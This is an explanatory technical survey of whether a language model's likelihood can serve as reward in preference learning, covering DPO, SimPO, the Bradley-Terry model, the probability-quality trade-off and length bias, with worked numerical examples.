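# How a response's likelihood under a language model relates to its reward in preference learning

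## Background: likelihood, reward and preference data

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. Preference learning, the stage of training that adapts a model to people's judgements, adds a reward, which is a score for how good a response is. The probability comes initially from training on large amounts of text, and it reflects what people tend to write. The reward comes from comparisons in which a person, or sometimes another model, picked the better of two responses. Several widely used training methods nonetheless treat some form of the probability as if it were the reward. Whether this is justified depends on which form they use and how closely it agrees with the reward.

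### How a model assigns a probability to a response

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens so far. The software draws one token, appends it and repeats the step until it draws an end token or reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole response is therefore the product of each token's probability given the prompt and the tokens before it. *Large Language Models* (2026) calls this the autoregressive factorization.

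Products of hundreds of small numbers are awkward to handle, so practitioners take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. Write x for the prompt, y for the response and y₁, y₂, … for its tokens. Write π for the policy, meaning the language model under training, seen as a distribution over responses to a prompt. The summed log-likelihood of the response is then

log π(y | x) = log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + log π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + …

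A probability is at most 1, so every term in this sum is zero or negative. A token with probability 0.37 contributes about −1.0, and a nearly certain token contributes almost nothing. Each additional token therefore lowers the sum or leaves it unchanged.

The average log-likelihood corrects for this by dividing the sum by the number of tokens, |y|:

log π(y | x) / |y|

This is a measure of how predictable the response is per token, whatever its length.

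The third quantity, the log-ratio, compares two models. Alongside the policy, most preference training keeps a reference model, π_ref, which is a fixed model and usually the one from which preference training started. The log-ratio is the difference between the two summed log-likelihoods:

log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)

A positive log-ratio means that the response is more probable under the policy than under the reference model. When the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, every response initially has a log-ratio of zero, however likely it is. The log-ratio measures change relative to the reference model, so a response can have a very low likelihood and a high log-ratio.

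### Why length matters

Suppose a person preferred a 200-token response to a 100-token one, and the policy's likelihoods for the two are as follows.

| | Tokens | Average log-likelihood | Summed log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred response | 200 | −1.0 | −200 |
| Rejected response | 100 | −1.2 | −120 |

The preferred response has a higher average log-likelihood per token than the rejected one, with a typical token probability of 0.37 against 0.30. Its total log-likelihood is lower only because it is longer. The totals differ by 80, which makes the rejected response about 5 × 10³⁴ times as probable.

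The log-ratio also depends on the reference model, so it can't be computed from the table alone. If the reference model's sums are −205 for the preferred response and −118 for the rejected one, the log-ratios are +5 and −2. If the sums are −190 and −125, the same policy has log-ratios of −10 and +5, which reverses the order.

The length problem is well known in multiple-choice evaluation, where a common method is to compute the log-likelihood of each answer option and take the highest. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) warns that with raw sums this method may often just select the shortest option. Its remedies include dividing the sum by the number of tokens, or by the number of bytes, which does not depend on the model's tokenizer. The same bias does more damage in training. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) point out in *SimPO* that when the preferred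 response is longer, a policy that must give it the higher sum has to artificially inflate the probabilities of long sequences, which raises the risk of degenerate text.

However, padding a response with predictable text can raise its average log-probability. If we append 100 very predictable filler tokens, at −0.2 each, to the rejected response in the table, its sum falls from −120 to −140, but its average rises from −1.2 to −0.7, which is higher than the preferred response's −1.0. Averaging removes the automatic penalty on length, but length can still affect the score.

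### From preference pairs to a reward

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues describe the usual way of collecting preference data in *Direct Preference Optimization*. A model that has already learned from example responses produces two answers to a prompt, and a human labeler marks the better one without scoring either. Each entry in the dataset therefore contains a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected response. The labeler can also be a model. For some of their experiments, Meng and colleagues sampled five responses per prompt and used a ranking model called PairRM to choose the best as the preferred response and the worst as the rejected one.

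Getting from choices to scores takes an assumption about how people choose. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out in two steps. Each item has a hidden positive strength, and the chance that a judge picks one item over another is the first item's share of their combined strength. Writing each strength as the exponential of a reward r then gives

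P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance of winning, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has a 95% chance.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of preference-learning methods, lists two ways in which real preferences violate this assumption. People can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A when different qualities decide different comparisons. Annotators also differ, and pairwise choices cannot reveal what separate groups of them want. A single reward fitted to such data describes something like a composite annotator, who may not exist. This limits any later finding that likelihood "matches reward", because the reward is itself an approximation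 of people's preferences.

An explicit reward model is a separate network that learns to output such a score for a prompt and a response. Developers usually build it from a language model by adding a small layer that converts the network's internal state at the last token into one number. For each pair, training minimises

−log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected))

This loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the preferred response leads by 2, and 2.13 when it trails by 2. Pairs that the reward model puts in the wrong order therefore influence training the most. As Zhao (2026) observes in *From Approximation to Emergence*, the procedure is ordinary logistic regression with the difference between the two scores as the input.

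Because the loss contains only that difference, the scores have no absolute meaning. Adding 5 to the score of every response to one prompt changes none of the predicted preferences. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if the difference between them depends only on the prompt. Equivalent reward functions imply the same preferences and the same best policy under the usual training goal. Preference data alone therefore cannot identify a unique reward function. According to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), the reward function becomes unique once the reward of one reference response is known. Developers have often shifted the scores to average zero for each prompt.

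A response with a reward of 4 on one prompt is not necessarily better than a response with a reward of 1 on another. A correlation between likelihood and reward computed across many prompts therefore mixes differences in quality with per-prompt offsets that the preference data do not determine. Comparing responses to the same prompt avoids this problem.

Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly. A correct ranking is enough for choosing the best of several candidates, but not for the training objective described next, which also depends on the size of the gaps between rewards.

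### The usual training goal

With a reward in hand, developers train the policy to produce high-scoring responses without straying far from the reference model. The standard objective is to maximise

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the expectation runs over prompts and over the policy's own responses. The KL divergence (short for Kullback-Leibler) measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another; here it is zero when policy and reference model are identical, and it grows as the policy puts weight on responses that are improbable under the reference model. The constant beta (β) sets the price of moving. A large beta keeps the policy close to its starting point, and a small one leaves more room to chase reward.

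The KL divergence is the average log-ratio over responses drawn from the policy. Implementations estimate it by sampling a response, computing its summed log-likelihood under both models and subtracting. The effective reward for each response is its original reward minus beta times its log-ratio. With a beta of 0.1, a log-ratio of 20 lowers the reward by 2 points.

An explicit reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data, and Rafailov and colleagues note that the KL penalty keeps the policy close to such text. The penalty also preserves variety, since a policy that maximised reward alone could collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Lambert reports that a KL penalty is still the most popular restraint of this kind in 2026, although many developers of reasoning models have removed it, partly because their reward functions are less open to exploitation. The penalised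 objective also has an exact solution, in which the log-ratio gives the reward up to a constant that depends only on the prompt. Much of the theory of likelihood as reward starts from this solution.

### Why use likelihood as a reward

Fitting a reward model and then running reinforcement learning against it is cumbersome because it requires training several large models and sampling from the policy throughout. If the policy's own likelihoods could serve as the reward, much of this training and sampling could become unnecessary.

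Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a policy on preference pairs without an explicit reward model. It defines the reward as beta times the log-ratio of a response's likelihood under the policy to its likelihood under a reference model, so it still needs the reference model. Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO) uses the response's average log-likelihood under the policy instead, which removes the reference model and further reduces memory use and computation. Both methods still learn from labeled pairs.

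Labels are also a large expense, and some researchers hope to do without them. *Generalist Reward Models* (Li, Xu et al., 2025) describes human preference datasets as slow and expensive to build, and argues that any model trained to predict the next token already contains a reward. For a complete response, that reward equals the summed log-likelihood times a constant, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (Wang, Hou et al., 2026) uses likelihood for a similar reason. It addresses open-ended writing, where no program can check whether an answer is correct and a judge model requires either annotated data or a costly proprietary system.

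A third argument is that training should match use. A finished model generates text without the reference model, so Meng and colleagues argue that the reward in training should resemble the quantity that guides generation, which they take to be approximately the average log-likelihood. The log-ratio can conflict with this quantity, because a policy can give the preferred response the higher log-ratio and still give the rejected one the higher average log-likelihood. The argument is strongest for beam search, which keeps several candidate texts and commonly ranks them by average log-likelihood. It is weaker for ordinary sampling, which draws one token at a time and never computes that average.

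All three arguments concern cost or consistency, and none of them shows that likely text is good. Li and colleagues offer the intuition that responses common in the training data get a higher likelihood, and therefore a higher reward. An example from Rafailov and colleagues shows the problem with this intuition. If half of all people believe a misconception, a language model should contain information about it but should not present it as true in half of its answers. In writing experiments, Wang and colleagues found that rewarding a model for its own confidence led it to use safe, high-probability phrasing with less content.

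Whether likelihood can stand in for reward is an empirical question with three parts. The first is whether the more probable of two responses to the same prompt also tends to have the higher reward. The second is whether a formula can compute reward from likelihoods and, if so, how accurate it is on preference pairs not used in training. The third is whether training a policy on the assumed relationship produces better responses.

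## Theory: what the mathematics implies about likelihood and reward

The exact solution to the usual training objective relates the reward to the log-ratio, and relates it to the likelihood by itself only in a special case.

### The optimal policy and its inversion

For a single prompt x, the goal is to maximise an average over the policy's own responses:

average of [ r(x, y) − β log π(y | x) + β log π_ref(y | x) ]

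Now define a distribution that reweights the reference model by the exponential of the reward:

π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The partition function Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β) over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and substituting into the goal turns it into

β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π\*)

Z(x) does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore π\*.

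Solving the same formula for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β [log π\*(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

This is the step on which Rafailov and colleagues built DPO. The obstacle is Z(x). With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10⁵⁰⁰ different 100-token responses, and even a sampled estimate of the sum is expensive. (Z(x) does have a simple exact value if the reward is a response's quantile among the reference model's own responses.) Comparisons avoid the problem. Two responses to the same prompt share the same β log Z(x), so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other:

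r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = β × (log-ratio of y₁ − log-ratio of y₂)

The Bradley-Terry model needs only this difference. In *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show that the cancellation extends to any number of responses, as long as the loss uses only relative rewards, such as each response's reward minus the average of the others.

DPO replaces π\* in the formula with the policy being trained. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this loses no generality, because for every reward function, some policy's scaled log-ratio implies the same preferences.

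For any two language models that give every response some probability, beta times the log-ratio between them is a reward for which one model is the optimal update of the other. This is as true of a badly trained policy as of a good one, so the mathematics does not guarantee that the reward agrees with people's judgements. Only the data and the training can make it agree.

### A worked example with three responses

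Suppose that a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, and that beta is 1.

| | Reference probability | Reward | Reference probability × exp(reward) | Optimal probability | Log-likelihood | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.28 | −1.28 | −0.77 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.38 | −0.97 | 0.23 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | 0.739 | 0.34 | −1.07 | 1.23 |

The fourth column sums to Z = 2.15, and dividing each entry by Z gives the optimal probabilities. The optimal policy makes B the most likely response, although C has the highest reward. The log-ratios rank the three responses correctly by reward, and the differences between them exactly equal the differences in reward. Adding log Z (0.77) to each log-ratio recovers the rewards 0, 1 and 2.

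B is more likely than C under the optimal policy because it was more likely under the reference model. The gap in log-likelihood between two responses under the optimal policy is their gap under the reference model plus their reward gap divided by beta. C's reward is 1 higher than B's, but C was a third as likely under the reference model, which put its log-likelihood log 3, or 1.10, below B's. A smaller beta would put C ahead of B. At a beta of 0.5, the optimal probabilities of A, B and C are 0.07, 0.27 and 0.66. At a beta of 5, they are 0.54, 0.33 and 0.13, the same order as under the reference model.

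With full-length responses, the starting gap can be far larger. In the earlier example of a 200-token preferred response and a 100-token rejected one, the reference model's summed log-likelihoods were −205 and −118. With a beta of 0.1, the preferred response would need a reward lead of more than 8.7 for the optimal policy to give it the higher sum. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a judge would pick a response with a lead of that size 99.98% of the time. So even the optimal policy can give many preferred responses a lower likelihood than the rejected ones.

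### When likelihood alone equals reward

The reference model drops out of the formula if it gives every response the same probability. Its log-likelihood is then a constant, and

r(x, y) = β log π\*(y | x) + a constant for the prompt

With a uniform reference, the three rewards above would give probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, and successive log-likelihoods would differ by exactly 1. Beta times the log-likelihood equals the reward up to a constant only when the reference is uniform.

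A KL penalty against a uniform reference equals an entropy bonus, up to a constant. Entropy is the average negative log-probability of a policy's own responses, so it measures how widely the policy spreads its probability. Reinforcement learning with this bonus is called maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, use it to give SimPO a theoretical basis. With α as the weight on entropy, they derive r = α log π + α log Z(x) in a way that closely parallels the derivation of DPO.

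The assumption is a strong one. Almost all sequences of tokens are gibberish, and a uniform reference treats them as equal to normal sentences. The reward would then have to account for grammar, spelling and relevance as well as everything a human judge cares about. In ordinary preference training the reference model already supplies most of this, and the policy's likelihood mixes the two:

β log π\*(y | x) = r(x, y) + β log π_ref(y | x) − β log Z(x)

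Even if the reference model is not uniform, the policy's log-likelihood can still rise in proportion to the reward, provided the reference model's log-likelihood already does, although the scale will differ. This condition is a precise version of the idea that likely text is good text. Nothing in the derivation supports it, so evidence for it has to come from measurement.

### Deriving a reward from the logits

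Another argument infers a reward from the language model itself. It uses inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward under which a given behaviour would be optimal. *Capturing Nuanced Preferences* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to a language model without a reference model, to use a large model's likelihoods as a training signal for a smaller one.

They treat writing as a series of decisions in which each token earns a token-level reward u. The Q-value of a token is its own reward plus the value of what can follow:

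Q(yₜ) = u(yₜ) + log Σ exp Q(yₜ₊₁)

The sum runs over every possible next token, and the logarithm of the sum acts as a smooth version of the maximum.

They then assume that the Q-values equal the model's logits, the raw token scores that the softmax function turns into probabilities. Let fₜ be the logit of the chosen token at position t, and Zₜ the sum of the exponentials of all the logits at that position. The token's log-probability is fₜ − log Zₜ, and its reward, from the equation above, is fₜ − log Zₜ₊₁. The two differ only in which position's log Z is subtracted, except that the last token's reward is just its logit, because no position follows it.

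Here is a made-up response of three tokens.

| Token | Logit | log Z at its position | Log-probability | Token reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 6.0 | −1.0 | −2.5 |
| 2 | 7.0 | 7.5 | −0.5 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 4.2 | −0.2 | 4.0 |
| Sum | | | −1.7 | 4.3 |

The sums differ by 6.0, which is log Z at the first position. The normalisers at positions 2 and 3 appear once in each column, so they cancel. Sums that collapse in this way are called telescoping sums, and the general result is

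total reward = log π(y | x) + log Z₁

Z₁ depends only on the prompt, so for a given prompt, the reward of a whole response is its summed log-likelihood plus a constant. Li and colleagues' formula for the reward inside any next-token predictor has the same form.

The individual token rewards mean much less than their total. Adding 10 to every logit at position 2 changes none of the model's probabilities, but it changes the first two token rewards to −12.5 and 12.8. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) points out that the logits can be shifted this way. It also proves, more generally, that a language model is always optimal for *some* token-level reward, though possibly not a well-behaved one.

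That generality makes the argument weak evidence about quality. Applied to a model trained on misspelled text, the same steps would yield a reward that favours misspellings. Gu and colleagues acknowledge a milder form of the problem. A model may give "pros and cons" a higher probability than "cons and pros" because the first is more common, even though the two phrases mean the same. To correct for this, the researchers combine the likelihood with the probability that the large model picks the response in a multiple-choice question. That probability gets 80% of the weight, and most of the improvement in their training experiments depended on it.

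Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues apply the same telescoping to the goal with a KL penalty. Each token's Q-value then also contains beta times the token's log-probability under the reference model, and the total reward is beta times the log-ratio, plus a constant for the prompt. The two derivations differ only in the goal for which the policy is assumed to be optimal. The log-ratio is the appropriate choice for a policy trained with a KL penalty.

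In the token-level version, beta times a token's log-ratio equals that token's reward plus the change in the value of the text so far. A token that earns no reward of its own can therefore have a high log-ratio because it leads to a good continuation.

### Where the division by length comes from

Gu and colleagues' derivation ends with the summed log-likelihood, but the reward that they use is the average. They drop the constant log Z₁, since it cancels in comparisons, and then divide by the number of tokens. Their stated reason is to avoid a bias towards longer sequences. (As a score, the raw sum actually favours shorter ones.)

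Unlike dropping a constant, dividing by length can reverse preferences, as it does for the 200-token and 100-token responses in the earlier example. The order of the two steps also matters, because dividing first would leave a term log Z₁ / |y|, which differs between responses of different lengths and so would not cancel.

In their derivation of SimPO, Çağatan and Akgün describe the division by length, and the fixed margin by which the preferred response's reward should exceed the other's, as practical additions that do not follow from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. Choosing a suitable reference model does not justify the average either. Sun and colleagues fit SimPO into their general framework for preference losses and note that the reference model it would need is not a valid probability distribution. For the log-ratio to equal the average log-likelihood, the reference probability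 of a response would have to be π(y | x) raised to the power 1 − 1/|y|. That is larger than π(y | x) for every response with a probability between 0 and 1, so the reference probabilities would sum to more than 1.

A different training goal does come close to producing the average. Çağatan and Akgün divide the entropy bonus itself by length when they run reinforcement learning, because a policy could otherwise collect more of the bonus just by writing more. The policy that maximises this modified goal satisfies

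r(x, y) = (α / |y|) × (log π(y | x) + 1) + a constant for the prompt

This is the average log-likelihood times α, plus a term α / |y| that is tiny for long responses. So the average log-likelihood would be nearly the right reward for a policy optimal under a per-token entropy bonus. Neither pretrained models nor policies trained with an ordinary KL penalty were optimized with such a bonus.

The average is therefore better justified on practical grounds, because it removes the automatic penalty on long responses and resembles the score that beam search uses.

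### Reward against likelihood under the earlier model

The formula for the optimal policy also has a consequence for likelihood under the model as it was *before* preference training. Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, call this earlier model the prior. It plays the role of the reference model, and the formula rearranges to

log π_ref(y | x) + r(x, y) / β = log π\*(y | x) + log Z(x)

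If two responses are equally likely under the trained policy, the one that was more likely under the prior must have the lower reward. In the three-response example, B and C end up with similar probabilities (0.38 and 0.34), but B was three times as likely as C under the prior, and its reward is lower by 1.

Tan and colleagues' proposition is about large samples. Draw N responses from the trained policy and average both sides of the equation. With high probability,

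average log π_ref + (average reward) / β ≈ log Z − H

where H is the entropy of the trained policy. In the example the average log-likelihood under the prior is −1.388 and the average reward is 1.064, which add up to about −0.32. Log Z minus the entropy is 0.77 − 1.09, also −0.32.

The proof uses typical sets, an idea from information theory. Here the typical set contains every collection of N responses whose average negative log-probability under the trained policy is within a small distance ε of the entropy. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that a random collection falls outside this set is at most V / (Nε²), where V is the variance of the log-probability across responses, so it shrinks towards zero as N grows. Inside the typical set, replacing log π\* with log π_ref + r/β − log Z gives the proposition.

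The argument requires finite entropy and variance, which Tan and colleagues prove for Transformer models, the standard architecture. But if log-probabilities have a standard deviation of 50, Chebyshev's inequality requires 50,000 responses to guarantee a 95% probability that the sum is within 1 of the constant. For these models, the same paper gives a sharper bound on the probability of a larger deviation, which shrinks exponentially with the number of responses.

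N is the number of responses, and the average is taken over each response's *summed* log-likelihood, so the proposition does not directly describe average log-likelihood per token. If a policy starts to write longer answers, the average per response falls even when every token is as predictable as before.

The proposition also assumes that the trained policy is exactly optimal for the reward. For models trained without an explicit reward model, Tan and colleagues define the reward from the log-ratio. The assumption then holds automatically, but the result becomes much less informative, because the log-likelihood under the prior plus the log-ratio equals the log-likelihood under the policy by definition. This is true regardless of whether people like the responses.

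### Does the trade-off extend across sampling settings?

In large samples from one fixed policy, the average reward and the average log-likelihood each settle near their expected values, so repeated samples cluster around a single point. The small scatter that remains has the same correlation between reward and log-likelihood as the individual responses do. If likelier responses tend to have higher rewards, then so do samples with a higher average likelihood. The near-constant sum in the proposition therefore does not by itself establish that lowering likelihood raises reward.

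A trade-off can appear only if something else changes the averages. In a demonstration with artificial data, Tan and colleagues construct samples spread evenly over ten bands of average log-likelihood. With real models, they vary the sampling temperature, which flattens the token probabilities when it is high and sharpens them when it is low. They also apply filters such as top-k sampling, which keeps only the k most probable tokens.

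Each such change produces a new distribution over responses. The equation for a single response still holds, but averaging it over the new distribution gives

average log π_ref + (average reward) / β = log Z + average log π\*

and the last term now depends on the setting. Sampling that favours the policy's likeliest responses raises it. The extra can go to likelihood, to reward or to both.

The three-response example shows that there need not be a trade-off between likelihood and reward. A policy that always gives its most probable response gives B every time, with a reward of 1 and a log-likelihood of −1.20 under the prior. At a very high temperature, it picks A, B and C equally often. The average reward is still 1, but the average log-likelihood falls to −1.34.

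Tan and colleagues offer an argument for the step from one setting to another. Suppose a filter removes the same tokens from the trained policy and the prior, and keeps the relative probabilities of the remaining tokens unchanged. The filtered policy is then the filtered prior reweighted by exp(r/β), so a filter that raises likelihood under the prior should lower the reward. They present this as an intuition from a simplified case, and that description seems right. The second condition rules out temperature, one of the main things they vary. Even where both conditions hold, each filter has its own partition function and entropy, and therefore its own constant.

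The trade-off across settings is thus an empirical claim, supported by a strong negative correlation in the measurements. This negative correlation can coexist with a positive correlation between likelihood and reward among individual responses, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox.

### Preference training as likelihood estimation

The derivation of DPO treats preference training as fitting reward differences. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence*, arrive at the same loss from another direction. The paper's subtitle is "Your Reward Model is Secretly an NLL Estimator", where NLL stands for negative log-likelihood. They start from a probability model with an unknown normalising constant:

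p(y | x) = μ(y | x) exp(β × log-ratio of y) / Z(x)

Here μ is a proposal distribution, meaning one from which it is easy to draw samples, and this Z(x) is the constant that makes p add up to 1. Chen and colleagues treat the preferred responses as draws from the optimal policy and fit p to them by maximum likelihood. For each preferred response, training minimises

−β × (log-ratio of the preferred response) + log Z(x)

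The first term is easy to compute. The second is again a sum over all possible responses, so they estimate it from the preferred response and a few others drawn from μ. With just one other response, the loss becomes

−log σ(β × log-ratio of the preferred response − β × log-ratio of the other response)

This is the DPO loss. The rejected response now has a different job: it is a sample for estimating the normalising constant.

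The model being fitted, p, is generally not the policy. The two coincide if beta is 1 and μ is the reference model. Z(x) is then 1 and doesn't need to be estimated, and the exact loss reduces to ordinary supervised training on the preferred responses. With a beta of 0.1, a response that is e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times as likely under the policy as under the reference model is boosted in p by only a factor of e (about 2.7) before normalisation.

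The assumption that preferred responses are draws from the optimal policy is also doubtful, because a labeler usually picks the better of two responses from the same model. In the three-response example, if the reference model produces both candidates and the labeler follows the Bradley-Terry model, the preferred response is A, B or C with probabilities 0.47, 0.37 and 0.16. Under the optimal policy, the probabilities are 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. DPO does not need the assumption about the optimal policy, because the same loss follows from the Bradley-Terry model.

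Still, the likelihood reading suggests which rejected responses to use. The gradient of log Z(x) is an average over responses drawn from p, so responses with a high weight under p should give a better estimate. Chen and colleagues' method, MC-PO, scores several candidates with the current policy and samples the rejected one with probability proportional to exp(β × log-ratio). They tested it on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using a dataset with seven ranked responses per prompt. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark where a judge model compares answers with those of GPT-4, MC-PO won 35.8% of comparisons, against 33.7% for DPO with randomly chosen rejected responses. With three rejected responses per prompt, the figures were 37.4% and 34.4%. Always choosing the candidate with the lowest weight gave worse and more variable results.

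These gains fit the estimation account, but they may also have arisen because DPO's gradient is larger when the rejected response has a high implicit reward. The policy would then learn more from such responses whether or not they serve as estimates. However, a rejected response isn't useful merely because it resembles the preferred one. When Chen and colleagues made the rejected response by swapping two tokens in the preferred one, DPO's win rate fell to 1.1%. When the same corrupted copy was one of several candidates, MC-PO still reached 29.0%, compared with 23.6% for choosing a candidate at random.

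## Correlations between likelihood and reward on generated text

Researchers were measuring how probability relates to text quality before preference training became common. According to Tan and colleagues, several studies, including Zhang and colleagues (2021) and Meister and colleagues (2022), found that quality rises with probability up to a point and then falls, although many researchers had the intuition that likelier text is better. Meister and colleagues placed the peak near the entropy of human-written text, and suggested that good text carries about as much information as ordinary language does. Beam search provides an example of the decline. Zenn and Geiping (2026) note in *When are likely answers right?* that it often finds repetitive text, and that widening the search lowers quality.

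### The Llama 2 experiment

Tan and colleagues examined the relationship between likelihood and reward after preference training. They used three 7-billion-parameter models built on Llama 2: the prior (the model before preference training), a reward model for helpfulness, and a policy trained with reinforcement learning against that reward model. The policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 prompts under each of 25 sampling settings (five sampling methods at five temperatures from 0.5 to 1.5), for a total of 50,000 responses. For each response, they recorded the reward and the summed log-likelihood under the prior.

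Across individual responses, log-likelihood and reward had a rank correlation of +0.38, where 1 means the two orderings are the same and −1 means one reverses the other.

Tan and colleagues then compared whole collections of responses, which they call corpora. For each corpus, they drew 200,000 responses with replacement from the 2,000 in a setting, then averaged the log-likelihoods and the rewards. They built 2,000 corpora per setting, or 50,000 in total. The Pearson correlation between the two averages, which measures how closely they follow a straight line, was −0.93.

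Higher temperatures produced a lower average likelihood and a higher average reward. At a temperature of 1, every filter on the token probabilities raised likelihood and lowered reward compared with unfiltered sampling. Both results fit the trade-off their proposition predicts, but one comparison they cite in support seems to contradict it. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total, and they report a lower reward for a total of 0.95 than for 0.90. Under the trade-off, 0.95 should give a lower likelihood and therefore a higher reward, because it filters out fewer tokens.

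A toy version with 1,000 artificial strings gave similar correlations, +0.43 for single strings and −0.92 for corpora. This is more a check on the mathematics than independent evidence, because Tan and colleagues tuned the artificial distributions to make the single-string correlation positive. They also computed the corpus correlation only over corpora in the typical set, where the proposition guarantees a trade-off.

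Repeating the experiment with a DPO-trained model based on Mistral 7B gave a correlation of −0.97 between corpora. Such a model's reward is calculated from likelihoods, so this result is weak evidence of what people prefer.

### How both signs can hold

The reversal between single responses and corpora is the Simpson's paradox mentioned earlier. The following made-up example has three sampling settings with three responses each.

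| Setting | Log-likelihoods | Rewards | Average log-likelihood | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low temperature | −130, −90, −50 | 0.0, 1.0, 2.0 | −90 | 1.0 |
| Medium temperature | −140, −100, −60 | 0.2, 1.2, 2.2 | −100 | 1.2 |
| High temperature | −150, −110, −70 | 0.4, 1.4, 2.4 | −110 | 1.4 |

Within every setting, the more likely response has the higher reward. The correlation across all nine responses is +0.90, but the correlation across the three setting averages is −1. Most of the variation is within settings, where log-likelihoods span 80 points. Averaging removes that variation and leaves only the 10-point shifts between settings, where average reward falls as average log-likelihood rises.

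Tan and colleagues' correlation of +0.38 describes how likelihood relates to reward across individual responses, while their −0.93 describes how the average reward changes when a developer changes the sampling method. A preference method that treats likelihood as a reward depends on the first kind of relationship holding among responses to the same prompt.

### Limits of the design

The 50,000 corpora provide much less information than 50,000 independent ones would. If the log-likelihoods in one setting had a standard deviation of 50, averages over 200,000 resampled responses would differ by only about 0.1, while averages over fresh sets of 2,000 responses would differ by about 1.1. Each setting therefore contributes a cluster of nearly identical points, and the correlation of −0.93 effectively compares 25 settings. A correlation this strong among 25 points is unlikely to be due to chance,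 but the settings share the same five temperatures, so temperature alone may account for much of it.

Length also complicates the result, because the experiment used summed log-likelihood, which tends to fall as responses get longer. A reward model that favoured short responses would therefore create a positive correlation among individual responses even if per-token likelihood were unrelated to reward, while one that favoured long responses would lower the correlation. Length preferences are common. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.61 between reward and response length for five other reward models on the benchmark RewardBench 2. Without a per-token analysis, it is hard to tell whether length inflates the +0.38 correlation or hides a stronger relationship.

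The main experiment also covers only one model family and one reward model. Other models show no consistent trade-off between likelihood and quality across settings, at least when quality means correctness. Zenn and Geiping tested eight decoding methods on models from the Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Olmo 3 families, using six benchmarks that covered mathematics, science, medicine, code and instruction following. Changing a method's settings could almost always produce likelier answers, but accuracy fell about as often as it rose. The two studies are not directly comparable, because Zenn and Geiping measured likelihood under the model that wrote the answer, while Tan and colleagues measured it under the prior. Still, Zenn and Geiping's results make it doubtful that less likely text is better in general.

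Finally, the +0.38 correlation was computed across responses to 1,000 different prompts. As explained earlier, preference data do not determine how rewards for one prompt compare with rewards for another. Prompts also differ in how predictable their answers are. Suppose two answers to a simple factual question have average log-likelihoods of −0.5 and −0.6 and rewards of 2.0 and 2.2, and two answers to a hard question have average log-likelihoods of −1.5 and −1.6 and rewards of −1.0 and −0.8. The correlation across all four answers is strongly positive, but for each question the less likely answer has the higher reward.

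### Correlations among responses to the same prompt

The gap between pooled and within-prompt correlations is large in practice. In Fein and colleagues' tests on the AlpacaEval prompts, the correlation between reward and length had an average size of 0.32 when they pooled the prompts and 0.10 within prompts. An existing correction for length bias cut the pooled figure to 0.04, but the within-prompt figure rose slightly to 0.12.

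The within-prompt correlation can also be a better guide than the pooled correlation to what happens in training. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) examines models that write out their reasoning before answering. It correlates the length of the reasoning with the likelihood of the correct answer after it, using 1,000 reasoning texts for each of 100 problems per dataset. With the answer's log-probability as the measure, the average within-prompt correlation was clearly negative, and reasoning shortened rapidly at the start of training. With plain probability on the mathematics benchmark MATH, the pooled correlation was slightly negative but the average within-prompt correlation was slightly positive, and reasoning did not shorten rapidly.

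Zenn and Geiping measured both kinds of correlation between likelihood and correctness. Within a dataset, answers with a higher summed log-likelihood were usually correct more often. The relationship was strongest on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. On the instruction-following benchmark IFEval, it was negative for base models, which have been trained only to predict text. Some of the reported correlations are close to 1, but these come from sorting the answers into ten groups by likelihood and correlating the group averages, which removes most of the noise. Rank correlations on the individual answers were less extreme, and they changed little when Zenn and Geiping replaced the sum with the average log-likelihood per token.

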